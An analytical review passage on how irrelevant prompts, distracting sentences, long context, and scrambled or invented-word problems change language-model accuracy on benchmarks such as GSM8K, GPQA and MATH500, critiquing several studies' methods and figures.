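On the three smaller models, the off-topic prompts performed about as well as the best alternative. On the largest, they scored 5 points higher than PromptWizard and 13 points higher than a plain request for steps.

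### The best of 96 is not a typical prompt

The search scores up to 96 candidate prompts and reports one. The 73.2% was measured on new problems, so it is not inflated by luck on the problems used for the search. But the reported prompt was selected for its high score, and an arbitrary irrelevant prompt may do much worse. If off-topic prompts averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 96 would be expected to reach about 72%, although a typical one would be no better than the step-by-step request.

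Batorski and colleagues did collect some unselected prompts, such as a request for a field note about restoring a lighthouse lens, but they used them only to compare wording. The winning prompts were about as dissimilar to descriptions of the tasks as the unselected ones were. They did not report how many problems the models solved with the unselected prompts, so the experiment does not show how irrelevance alone affects accuracy.

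Some evidence suggests that irrelevant text doesn't usually help. When a smaller generator with 4 billion parameters wrote the candidates, the winning prompts for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 79.3% on GSM8K, below the 83.1% for a step-by-step request. Irrelevant text that wasn't selected for its effect can also do harm. According to The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*, MIT researchers found that adding material such as Wikipedia entries to GSM8K problems could lower accuracy considerably.

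Choosing prompts by their scores can also make sensible prompts look more effective than they are. When they gave GPT-3 no demonstrations, Webson and Pavlick could reproduce its published score on their task only with the exact prompt from the original paper. With every other prompt they tried, including proper instructions, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

### Cut-off answers

The baseline scores used to judge the off-topic prompts look too low. With a step-by-step request, Qwen3.5-27B solved 83.1% of GSM8K and 33% of MATH500. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, the older Qwen2.5 7B, about a quarter of the size, reached 90.9% on GSM8K with the same kind of request.

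A likely reason is that Batorski and colleagues limited every output to 256 tokens, which is less than 200 words of ordinary English. A worked solution to a competition problem often needs more than that, and a model that reaches the limit before stating an answer gets no credit. Requests for extra writing would then be especially damaging to scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.1% when prompted to give general principles first and 47.3% when prompted to recall similar problems first.

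Many of the off-topic prompts, by contrast, include instructions to be brief and leave out explanations. These instructions could raise the score by getting the model to state its answer within the limit, without improving its reasoning. The gains over the step-by-step request fit this explanation. They were largest on two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro (25 points) and GPQA (21 points), and there was no gain on the easier OpenBookQA. This pattern isn't conclusive, because the model already scored about 96% on OpenBookQA and had little room to improve. Running the same prompts with a much higher limit would show whether the explanation is right, but the paper contains no such test.

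Batorski and colleagues also searched for one prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3%, as good as the seven specialised prompts. It tells the model to apply a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and to return only the value or the option label. This is an ordinary and quite relevant instruction about the form of the answer, and it passed the word filter because it names no subject.

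Many of the stranger prompts also describe the task through metaphors. One prompt for multiple-choice questions describes four ledger entries, only one of which balances the account. Another describes several lenses, all but one of them clouded, with an instruction to ignore the clouded ones. A filter for forbidden words can't catch a metaphor for choosing one option and rejecting the rest, and a measure of similar wording may also miss it.

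Brevity does not explain every result. The winning MATH500 prompt for Qwen3.5-27B instructs the model to act as a scribe and describe the scratching quill and the smell of ink, which ought to use up the limit faster. It averaged 46%, against 33% for the step-by-step request. Perhaps the model left out most of the description, but the paper includes no outputs to confirm this. The difference is also only about 13 problems, because the researchers held back a fifth of any benchmark without its own training data for testing, which left 100 problems for MATH500.

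An experiment with the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, also gives some support to the view that more than format is involved. Batorski and colleagues split a winning MuSR prompt into parts and added them one at a time. The model did little better than guessing with only the rule about the final line, and it did best with the full prompt. They infer that every part is needed, but two of the additions lowered accuracy, and they did not test removing each part from the full prompt. In the main comparison, the off-topic prompts averaged 59% on MuSR and the plain request for steps scored 60%, so the strange wording gave this model no advantage over an ordinary instruction.

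### Gibberish

To test whether the stories matter, Batorski and colleagues had the generator write prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were meaningless strings such as "q9&1!x". The rest was sparse English, including "No extra text", "Do not write more" and the rule about the final answer. They tested these prompts on GPQA, which has four options per question, with three aims: to get right answers, wrong answers, or the first option every time. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models gave the right answer or the first option when that was the aim of the search.

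| Model | Right answer, readable prompt | Right answer, gibberish | First option, readable prompt | First option, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 32.2 | 29.3 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.3 | 35.6 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 54.4 | 55.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B was as accurate with the gibberish prompts as with the readable ones, and 14 points more accurate than with the best general prompt (41.1%). Batorski and colleagues take this as proof that structural constraints alone can change a model's behaviour. The result also supports the explanation from brevity, because the gibberish prompts retain almost no English except the instructions to stop early and answer with one letter. At least on GPQA, the stories seem to have added nothing to the effect of those instructions.

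Steering towards the first option did need readable language, especially in the largest model. The results for wrong answers were mixed. The two smallest models were wrong slightly more often with gibberish than with readable prompts, but Qwen3.5-27B was wrong 63% of the time with gibberish and 72% with readable prompts. Even 72% is not impressive, because random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time.

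### Prompts moved to another benchmark

Batorski and colleagues then tested the prompts they had found for OLMo 3 7B on other benchmarks and models. Prompts found on MATH500 still worked on GSM8K, where OLMo scored 84.8%, compared with 89.7% using prompts found on GSM8K itself. With prompts found on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, OLMo scored only 14.2% on GSM8K and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored only 0.1%.

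The researchers infer that the effect of such a prompt depends on the pairing of model and benchmark, but a score of 0.1% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, suggests a simpler cause, a mismatch in answer format. MedQA answers are letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, so a prompt that tells the model to finish with an option letter would make almost every GSM8K answer count as wrong. The two mathematics sets both require free-form answers, which may be why prompts transferred between them. The prompt used for all seven benchmarks avoids the problem by allowing for both a value and an option label.

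### Rigid scoring

The scoring method can create differences in measured performance between instructions, as it did between prompts with and without demonstrations. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the sensitivity to wording reported for language models. One common method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores the text it writes. Another accepts answers only in a fixed form, so a correct answer in different words is marked wrong.

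They rewrote the instructions for six benchmarks in 12 ways each, tested seven models, and scored the results both by these methods and with a judge. The judge was a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the two answers meant the same. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range cannot have a standard deviation that small.) On competition mathematics, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, the two approaches agreed.

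People checked the answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, and for 73% of the questions they gave the same verdict for all 12 wordings. Hua and colleagues emphasise how high that figure is, but the verdict switched between right and wrong at least once for about a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half of those from GPQA. Average accuracy can stay level while the wording changes which questions a model gets right.

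All 12 wordings described the task properly, so the study does not test irrelevant instructions. Its argument applies unequally to the two experiments that did. Rigid scoring creates differences between prompts, but Webson and Pavlick's main result was that they found no difference. Rigid scoring may have exaggerated the effect of their answer words, because they scored each answer by whether "yes" or "no" was more probable. They noticed that GPT-3 often ranked "yes" above "no" but "No" above "Yes" for the same question.

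Batorski and colleagues report differences in accuracy, which a scoring fault can produce. They cite Hua and colleagues' work but count an answer as right only if it exactly matches the expected one. A judge would accept correct answers in an unexpected form, but it would not help when the output limit had cut off the answer.

### Orders that the models did follow

The steering experiments are better evidence about whether newer models respond to an instruction's meaning. On three multiple-choice sets, selected prompts led Qwen3.5-27B to choose the first option in 99% to 100% of cases, compared with 89% to 92% for a direct order to do so. Batorski and colleagues describe such prompts as unrelated to the task, but the example they print, about breathing in a cave, includes a statement that when options are offered, only the first can be felt. A model that follows this prompt is responding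 to the meaning of a figure of speech, which would explain why gibberish worked much less well.

Batorski and colleagues also tried to make the models answer GSM8K problems with an even number, a prime number or a number below 10, whatever the problem. They write that direct instructions were usually weaker than disguised ones, but in their results the direct instructions worked better in 6 of 12 cases. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, gave a prime number 66% of the time when told to directly and 15% of the time with the disguised prompt.

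Batorski and colleagues included direct orders to answer wrongly only as a baseline, but the results contrast markedly with those for T0++, which kept judging implication when the prompt asked about grammar. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 4% of OpenBookQA questions wrong, but it got 92% wrong when told to pick the most incorrect answer. Llama 3.2 1B went only from 47% wrong with a step-by-step request to 58% with the order. The larger model clearly acted on the order's meaning. However, an order to answer wrongly still concerns the question at hand, and Batorski and colleagues did not repeat Webson and Pavlick's harder test, in which the instruction asks a different question about the same text.

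## Irrelevant material inside the problem

A model can ignore a strange instruction and still solve the problem that follows. Irrelevant text inside the problem is harder to ignore because it looks like the facts the model needs. Adding this text doesn't change the right answer, unlike removing a necessary fact.

### Three grades of distraction

The table shows three sentences that someone could add to the cafeteria problem (23 − 20 + 6 = 9) without changing its answer.

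| Kind of addition | Example | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic sentence | The cook wears size 8 shoes. | Hardly any |
| On-topic sentence with an unused number | The school next door has 14 apples. | 9 + 14 = 23 |
| Misleading detail | Two of the new apples are slightly bruised. | 9 − 2 = 7 |

A reader can rule out the shoe size by its subject alone, but has to check whose apples the question asks about to rule out the other school's apples. The bruised apples do belong to the cafeteria, and people often throw bruised fruit away, so subtracting them is an understandable mistake.

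### One added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. They varied whether the sentence was on topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with the story ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger, and whether its number was close in size to the problem's own numbers. The combinations produced GSM-IC, a data set of 58,052 problems, of which the researchers used 4,000.

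With one chain-of-thought demonstration, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Text-davinci-003 fell from 80% to 68.4%. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence said that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. Codex then ignored how long each bar lasts and answered $96. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960.

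Some of the loss may not be due to distraction. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that had been solved with at least one of their prompts, and Codex solved 60% of an unselected GSM8K sample with the same demonstration. A few of the 100 problems they kept were probably lucky successes that any change of wording could have undone. But luck doesn't explain why accuracy depended on the kind of sentence added. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an on-topic one. Mentioning a connected person instead of a stranger lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and using a number of similar size lowered it by about 4.

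Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems no matter which irrelevant sentence they added. This measure is very strict because each problem had about 40 versions. Even a model that got each version right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 versions of only 45% of the problems.

Simple remedies helped somewhat. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised Codex's accuracy to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. A demonstration that included an unneeded sentence, about Liz's peaches in a problem about apples, raised it to 76.8%. A vote over 20 answers helped much more, raising it to 88.1%.

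Voting had widened the gap between good and bad demonstrations in the experiments on LaMDA and NoRa, but here it narrowed the gap between original and altered problems from 23 points to 8. One reason is that the original problems were already so easy for Codex that voting could add only a point. Another is that at least one of the 20 attempts reached the right answer for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the added sentence rarely led every attempt to the same mistake.

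Shi and colleagues also warn that more demonstrations can make a model easier to distract. Their evidence for this is limited to problems of more than two steps.

| Codex accuracy (%) | One demonstration | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GSM8K problems | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| GSM-IC, two steps | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| GSM-IC, more than two steps | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| GSM-IC, more than two steps, told to ignore irrelevant facts | 76.0 | 70.6 |

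The researchers think the model overfitted to the longer prompt. The four demonstrations also had different content, including longer solutions, so their number may not be the cause.

### Details that suggest a calculation

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and produced 50 versions of each. For a further set, GSM-NoOp, they added a misleading detail that seems to matter but requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

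| Model | Without the misleading detail (%) | With it (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The often-repeated 65% drop seems to be Phi-3-mini's decline relative to its score on the original GSM8K problems. The early reasoning model o1-preview declined the least, but it still made mistakes of the same kind. One problem was to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and it included the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

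Demonstrations helped little. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the misleading detail. Most of the larger drops in accuracy remained, although some of the weaker models improved a good deal. In another, the eight demonstrations were other GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the extra detail. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Codex, by contrast, had benefited from a single demonstration of that kind, perhaps because a sentence about peaches is easier to dismiss than one about small kiwis.

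Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead match a problem to patterns from their training. They note that models tend to turn statements into operations regardless of context, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

### Objections to the pattern-matching claim

Mirzadeh and colleagues added misleading details to problems, and they also found that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues argued that several of the team's results could be due to chance. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they defend their own. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a significant drop on the changed problems in only 8 of 20 models. In several cases, the larger numbers in the new versions explained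 some or all of the drop.

This objection does not explain the losses on GSM-NoOp. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, while chance would typically move it by about 5, even if the test counts as only 100 separate problems.

A better objection is that people also make such mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults less accurate, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on their problems. Some of the problems can also be read another way. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, because the donation doesn't affect what the items cost. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the items kept. A person might reasonably do the same, because the question makes the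 donation a condition.

### The number and the hint

A misleading detail adds both a number and a hint about what to do with it. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated the effects of the two. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes made their own version, in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the misleading details and a person chose among them. They then wrote neutral sentences with the same numbers, and others with no digits. The models were given no worked examples but were asked to think step by step. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition, and with a clause that did require one more calculation.

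| Model | Neutral, no digits | Neutral, with the number | Misleading detail | Clause that needs a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |

Extra text alone barely hurt performance. An unused number hurt it somewhat, so models do sometimes use a number in the calculation just because it is there. Most of the drop came from the hint, and the misleading detail lowered performance three to seven times as much as the same number in a neutral sentence. These models also had more trouble leaving out a suggested step than carrying out an additional one.

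Gemma 2 9B lost 30 points here and 57 on Apple's set. The two sets used different details and prompts, so there is no single figure for how much a misleading detail lowers a model's score. The three models in the table date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. o1-preview's small loss suggests that reasoning models are less affected, although the distracting documents in *Lost in the Noise* lowered the performance of even strong ones.

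### Where the mistake arises inside the model

Qu and Gomes also traced the mistake inside Llama 3.3 70B. The model processes text in 80 layers, each of which revises an internal representation of every token. By measuring what they could read from these representations, they identified four stages. Names and other story details fade by layer 22, the model selects its operations by layer 36, it incorporates the problem's numbers at layer 40, and it forms the result by the last layer.

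To find the stage that fails, they took problems that Llama solved when they contained a neutral sentence but got wrong when they contained a misleading one. As the model processed the misleading version, they replaced its representation of the problem with the one from the neutral version. Replacing it before layer 22 fully restored the right answer's probability. By layer 36, the replacement restored only about a tenth, which suggests that the model had already chosen the wrong operations.

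The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Between layers 23 and 36, they found 134 heads that made the model less likely to start using the misleading detail and 163 that made it more likely. Doubling the output of the first group corrected 51% of the failed problems, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. But doubling the output of the second group also corrected 33%, so those heads do more than promote the mistake. When the researchers switched off both groups, Llama solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had solved before, mostly because it chose the wrong operations.

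Qu and Gomes conclude that models solve word problems in orderly stages and that a misleading detail corrupts one of them. This counts against the idea that models only match patterns. But a model that subtracts because the text mentions smaller fruit is still relying on a surface cue, so Mirzadeh and colleagues could be right about the corrupted stage.

### The expectation that every fact matters

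Models may also use unneeded facts because the problems they learned from rarely contained any. Shi and colleagues note that exam problems usually give only relevant information, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest the same of models' training problems. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number given, which works on almost all of GSM8K. Someone who knows how school problems are written might do the same.

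This would explain why permission to ignore facts helped Codex, since that sentence doesn't help with the arithmetic and only cancels the expectation that every fact will be used. It would also explain why a misleading detail is so harmful. A model that expects to use the five small kiwis has to find an operation for them, and subtraction is the obvious one, whereas there is no such obvious operation for the other school's apples. If the explanation is right, training on problems with unneeded facts should make models more robust.

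### Measured doses of distraction

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested this with GSM-DC, a set of computer-generated problems in which they could control the amount of distraction. Each problem starts as a graph, a network in which every point is a quantity and every arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In one problem, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The number of Meat Markets follows along a chain of arrows, from 3 to 4 to 16. (The researchers keep numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so the recorded answer is 1.)

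The program then adds quantities that the answer doesn't require. One is the number of supermarkets on another campus, which has no link to the rest. Another is the number of seafood shops, which is the sum of three quantities from the chain. Unneeded quantities may depend on needed ones but not the reverse, so the additions cannot affect the answer. Finally, the program turns every relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

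Because the graph contains the correct solution path, a program can check the model's steps as well as its answer. Path accuracy counts a solution as right if it uses all the needed quantities and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. A third score checks only the final answer.

Six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, attempted problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. All six did worse as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, Grok's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The stricter measures count it as a failure when a model calculates an irrelevant quantity, even if it then gives the user the correct answer.

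Distractors did more harm in longer problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m<sup>δ</sup>, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures the model's sensitivity to them. For Grok, they give a δ of 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value does not fit their own scores. It would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's rose only from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. The general trend the paper describes is more reliable than these exponents.

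Further training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, including on kinds of problem outside the training set. This supports the explanation based on expectation. It also counts against the view of Mirzadeh and colleagues that such training cannot easily fix the weakness, at least for distractors like those in GSM-DC, which are merely unused and do not suggest a wrong operation the way the detail about small kiwis does.

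### Filling the context window

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, used far more text. After a GSM8K question, they added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles that filled up to 90% of the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. They also tried three other changes: a pointless instruction, such as to put a colour before every adjective; a few harmless details about the story; and both together. The table shows the loss in percentage points for six of the 13 models, and the average for all models given each test. The three Claude models were not tested with the long irrelevant text because of limits on access.

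| Model | Long irrelevant text | Pointless instruction | Harmless details | Instruction and details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 20 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79 | 21 | 18 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 56 | 9 | 7 | 13 |

Each test used only 56 questions, and in most cases the model answered each question once. A loss of 4 points amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. The losses from long text are far too large to be chance, but they do not all come from distraction. Models failed to answer about 30% of the time and often repeated themselves endlessly. Llama 3.1 8B never produced an answer. A fair control would fill the same space with text that contains no information, to show how much of the loss comes from length alone.

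The prompt may have added to the harm by introducing the documents as context that the model "may find useful", which encourages the model to use documents it should ignore. Shi and colleagues had improved their model's score by telling it the opposite.

Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that accuracy losses hardly depended on the number of steps in a problem, whereas distractors in GSM-DC did more harm in longer problems. This may be because a Wikipedia page is unrelated to any step of the solution, while every step in GSM-DC requires a choice between needed and unneeded quantities that look alike. Chatziveroglou and colleagues also found that losses did not shrink steadily with model size, although a weak model has fewer right answers to lose.

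### Whether more reasoning steps help

The small losses of o1-preview raise the possibility that long chains of thought protect a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, examine this mathematically. They treat a chain of thought as one calculation repeated many times, where each step takes in the result of the previous step and the problem itself. They assume that a small change in either causes at most a proportionate change in the step's result, and that any difference passed on from the previous step shrinks. If someone alters the problem by an amount d, the difference after K steps is then at most

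(Aγ<sup>K</sup> + C(1 − γ<sup>K</sup>)/(1 − γ)) × d

The factor γ, which is below 1, is how much a difference from the previous step shrinks. C is the factor that multiplies the change in the problem, and A is the largest difference after the first step relative to d. As K grows, γ<sup>K</sup> approaches zero and the upper limit approaches Cd/(1 − γ). It stays above zero because the model takes in the altered problem again at every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of an altered problem but cannot remove it.

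The formula supports this less well than it appears to. If γ is 0.5 and C is 0.2, the limit approaches 0.4d, and it falls towards that value only if A is above 0.4. But the paper assumes that both versions of the problem start from the same blank state, so the first step can produce a difference of at most 0.2d. The limit then rises with more steps, from 0.3d towards 0.4d. More steps would help if the altered problem had already created a large difference before the first step, which a later theorem in the paper allows. An upper limit also shows only how large the effect could be, so a limit above zero does not prove that any effect remains.

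The assumption that differences shrink is also doubtful for misleading details. After o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis and wrote 83 for Sunday, its later steps did not reduce the error, and a model has to go back to correct such a mistake.

The researchers changed the wording of the prompt rather than adding irrelevant sentences, and measured how much the answers to each question varied, where 0 means they all agreed. On competition mathematics, the variation was 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 for a version of it trained on long reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. The theory predicts this drop, but the second model's greater accuracy could account for much of it, since it got 65% of the answers right compared with 46%, and right answers to the same question always agree.

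## Scrambled, meaningless and incomplete problems

A misleading detail about small kiwis leaves the original problem intact, so a solver can ignore the detail and still work out the answer. Other experiments damage the content that the solver needs. A correct answer can then be more suspicious than a wrong one, because the text may no longer determine it. How suspicious it is depends on what information remains. The table shows the cafeteria problem (23 − 20 + 6 = 9) damaged in three ways.

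| Operation | Example | What remains | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | "apples 23 cafeteria has A, lunch 20 for uses, more buys 6 and" | Every word, and perhaps all the information | 9 |
| Replace words with invented ones | "A cafeteria has 23 apples, norps 20 of them and then trells 6 more" | The structure | 9, if the prompt shows what the new words mean |
| Remove a premise | "A cafeteria uses 20 apples for lunch and buys 6 more" | A readable story without a starting number | Point out what is missing |

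### Shuffled facts

In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) studied transitive reasoning, which joins two facts through something they share. The question about Dambar Shah's grandchild requires this kind of reasoning. The researchers used QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that each come with two such facts, and 112 of the Bamboogle questions, for which they wrote the two facts using Wikipedia. They left the three demonstrations in the prompt intact and damaged only the facts that came with the final question.

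The models tested were Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Flan-T5, which Google had trained further on many reasoning tasks, including QASC. Bamboogle is the more informative set because the models knew few of its answers in advance. The scores below measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Facts supplied with a Bamboogle question | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 11B |
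|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22 |
| Both, intact | 74 | 96 |
| Both, words shuffled | 63 | 77 |
| Both, with gibberish answers | 49 | 97 |
| Both, with gibberish answers and words shuffled | 10 | 59 |

The shuffled facts were still very useful to both models. LLaMA 2 kept 84% of what the intact facts had added to its score, and Flan-T5 kept 74%. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the effect of shuffling alone as minimal, which understates the 19-point drop in Flan-T5's score.

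Much of the success on shuffled facts came from spotting a name or date of the right kind. If a question begins with "When", a model can look for a date among the jumbled words and will often be right. In the gibberish versions, the researchers blocked this shortcut by scrambling the letters of names that were answers and turning dates into meaningless words. Shuffling then lowered scores by 39 points for LLaMA 2 and 38 for Flan-T5, compared with 11 and 19 when the names and dates were real.

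With the words in order, gibberish answers did not hurt Flan-T5, while LLaMA 2 lost 25 points. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 learned something like transitive reasoning from its extra training, though they leave this for others to test. In a version of the test without written deductions, however, Flan-T5 scored 94 with both facts and 95 with only the second, which usually contains the answer. This counts against their suggestion, because Flan-T5 could apparently find the answer without combining the two facts.

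The QASC results support the same conclusion. Deleting the words that link the two facts breaks the inference, but it lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 2 13B by only 2 points and that of Flan-T5 by 7. Deleting the answer's words from the facts lowered their accuracy by 15 and 14 points. The smaller LLaMA 2 7B did depend on the linking words, and its accuracy fell by 27 points without them.

### Ignoring the order or restoring it

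A model may have high accuracy on shuffled text for either of two reasons. It may ignore word order, even in ordinary sentences, and react only to which words are present, or it may work out the original order and then reason as usual.

Sentences with reversible roles can show whether a model uses word order. "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" contain the same words, so a model that ignores order can only guess who gave the advice, even when the sentence is intact. Shuffling the words forces even the best possible reader to guess. A model that still does better than chance on the shuffled sentences must be getting the answer from another source, such as prior knowledge.

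Mehrafarin and colleagues ran a more direct test by asking the models to unscramble the facts. LLaMA 2 succeeded on 10% and Flan-T5 on 21%, mostly short sentences such as "a stopwatch is used to measure time". The researchers conclude that the models cannot have been restoring the order internally. That is probably right for long sentences, but the test is stricter than the question-answering task, because many shuffled sentences have more than one sensible order and a model may need to recover only one relation to answer the question.

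This kind of partial recovery does happen. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to turn scrambled English back into the original. The model exactly restored only about 23% of fully shuffled sentences of about 12 words. But on a scale from 0 to 1 for having the right grammatical relations between words, its output scored 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the scrambled input. With sentences of over 40 words, it almost never restored the original, although its output was still fluent. A model that repairs text in this way could reason correctly from a sentence that differs from the original.

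*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of several valid orders by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order and 23 wrong ones. Twelve models had to restore each scrambled expression and explain its meaning. The best model restored 31% when answering directly. Models often gave roughly the right meaning without restoring the correct order. However, the models have probably seen these stock phrases whole in training, and facts about an unfamiliar person may be harder to recognise from their parts.

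Letting the models write a line of reasoning first raised GPT-4o's score from 23% to 38% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 20% to 62%, though one small model did slightly worse. The argument that models cannot restore order is therefore much weaker for models that write a chain of thought than it was for LLaMA 2.

Shuffling whole sentences is a cleaner test because every fact stays readable. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) did this with computer-generated puzzles about positions on a grid. Each sentence places one object next to another, and the model must work out where one object lies relative to a second, possibly many steps away. Sentence order doesn't affect the answer, but GPT-4o did worse when the sentences were shuffled, with or without demonstrations, so it was evidently relying on their order to work through the problem.

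### Invented words for directions

In another version of these puzzles, McPheat and colleagues replaced the direction words, such as "left" and "above", with invented ones and gave the model no dictionary. Each of the five demonstrations began with a puzzle in the invented vocabulary, followed by the words "This is equivalent to the story" and the same puzzle in ordinary English. Every invented word appeared somewhere in these pairs, so the model could work out the meanings by comparing them. It then had to solve a new puzzle that used the invented words.

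| Steps needed | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The one-step puzzles are the most informative because they don't require combining facts and both models solve them almost perfectly in English. The fall to 0.37 and 0.51 must therefore come largely from failing to learn or use the new words. On puzzles with two or more steps, GPT-4o did about as well as guessing. McPheat and colleagues conclude that it cannot systematically understand and combine the new terms.

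The figures for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, suggest a narrower problem, with working out the vocabulary. At almost every puzzle length, its accuracy with invented words was about half its accuracy in English. The proportion was 52% for one step, 46% for two, 52% for five and 50% for ten. We would expect this if o4-mini worked out the vocabulary in about half its attempts and then reasoned as well as it does in English. If the invented words had also made the facts harder to combine, the proportion should have fallen as the puzzles got longer. Adding a short dictionary to the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

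GPT-4o could read the individual sentences of a puzzle but already had difficulty combining the facts when they were in English. It solved 21% of ordinary ten-step puzzles on its own. When it only had to translate them into a formal language, and a logic program then worked out the answer, about 90% came out right.

Invented names for the objects made little difference to either model, unlike invented directions. A solver only needs to recognise a name when it appears again, just as PaLM could do arithmetic with Greek letters in place of numbers. But the solver has to know what a direction means. Someone who does not know that "norp" means "left" cannot tell that it cancels out a step to the right.

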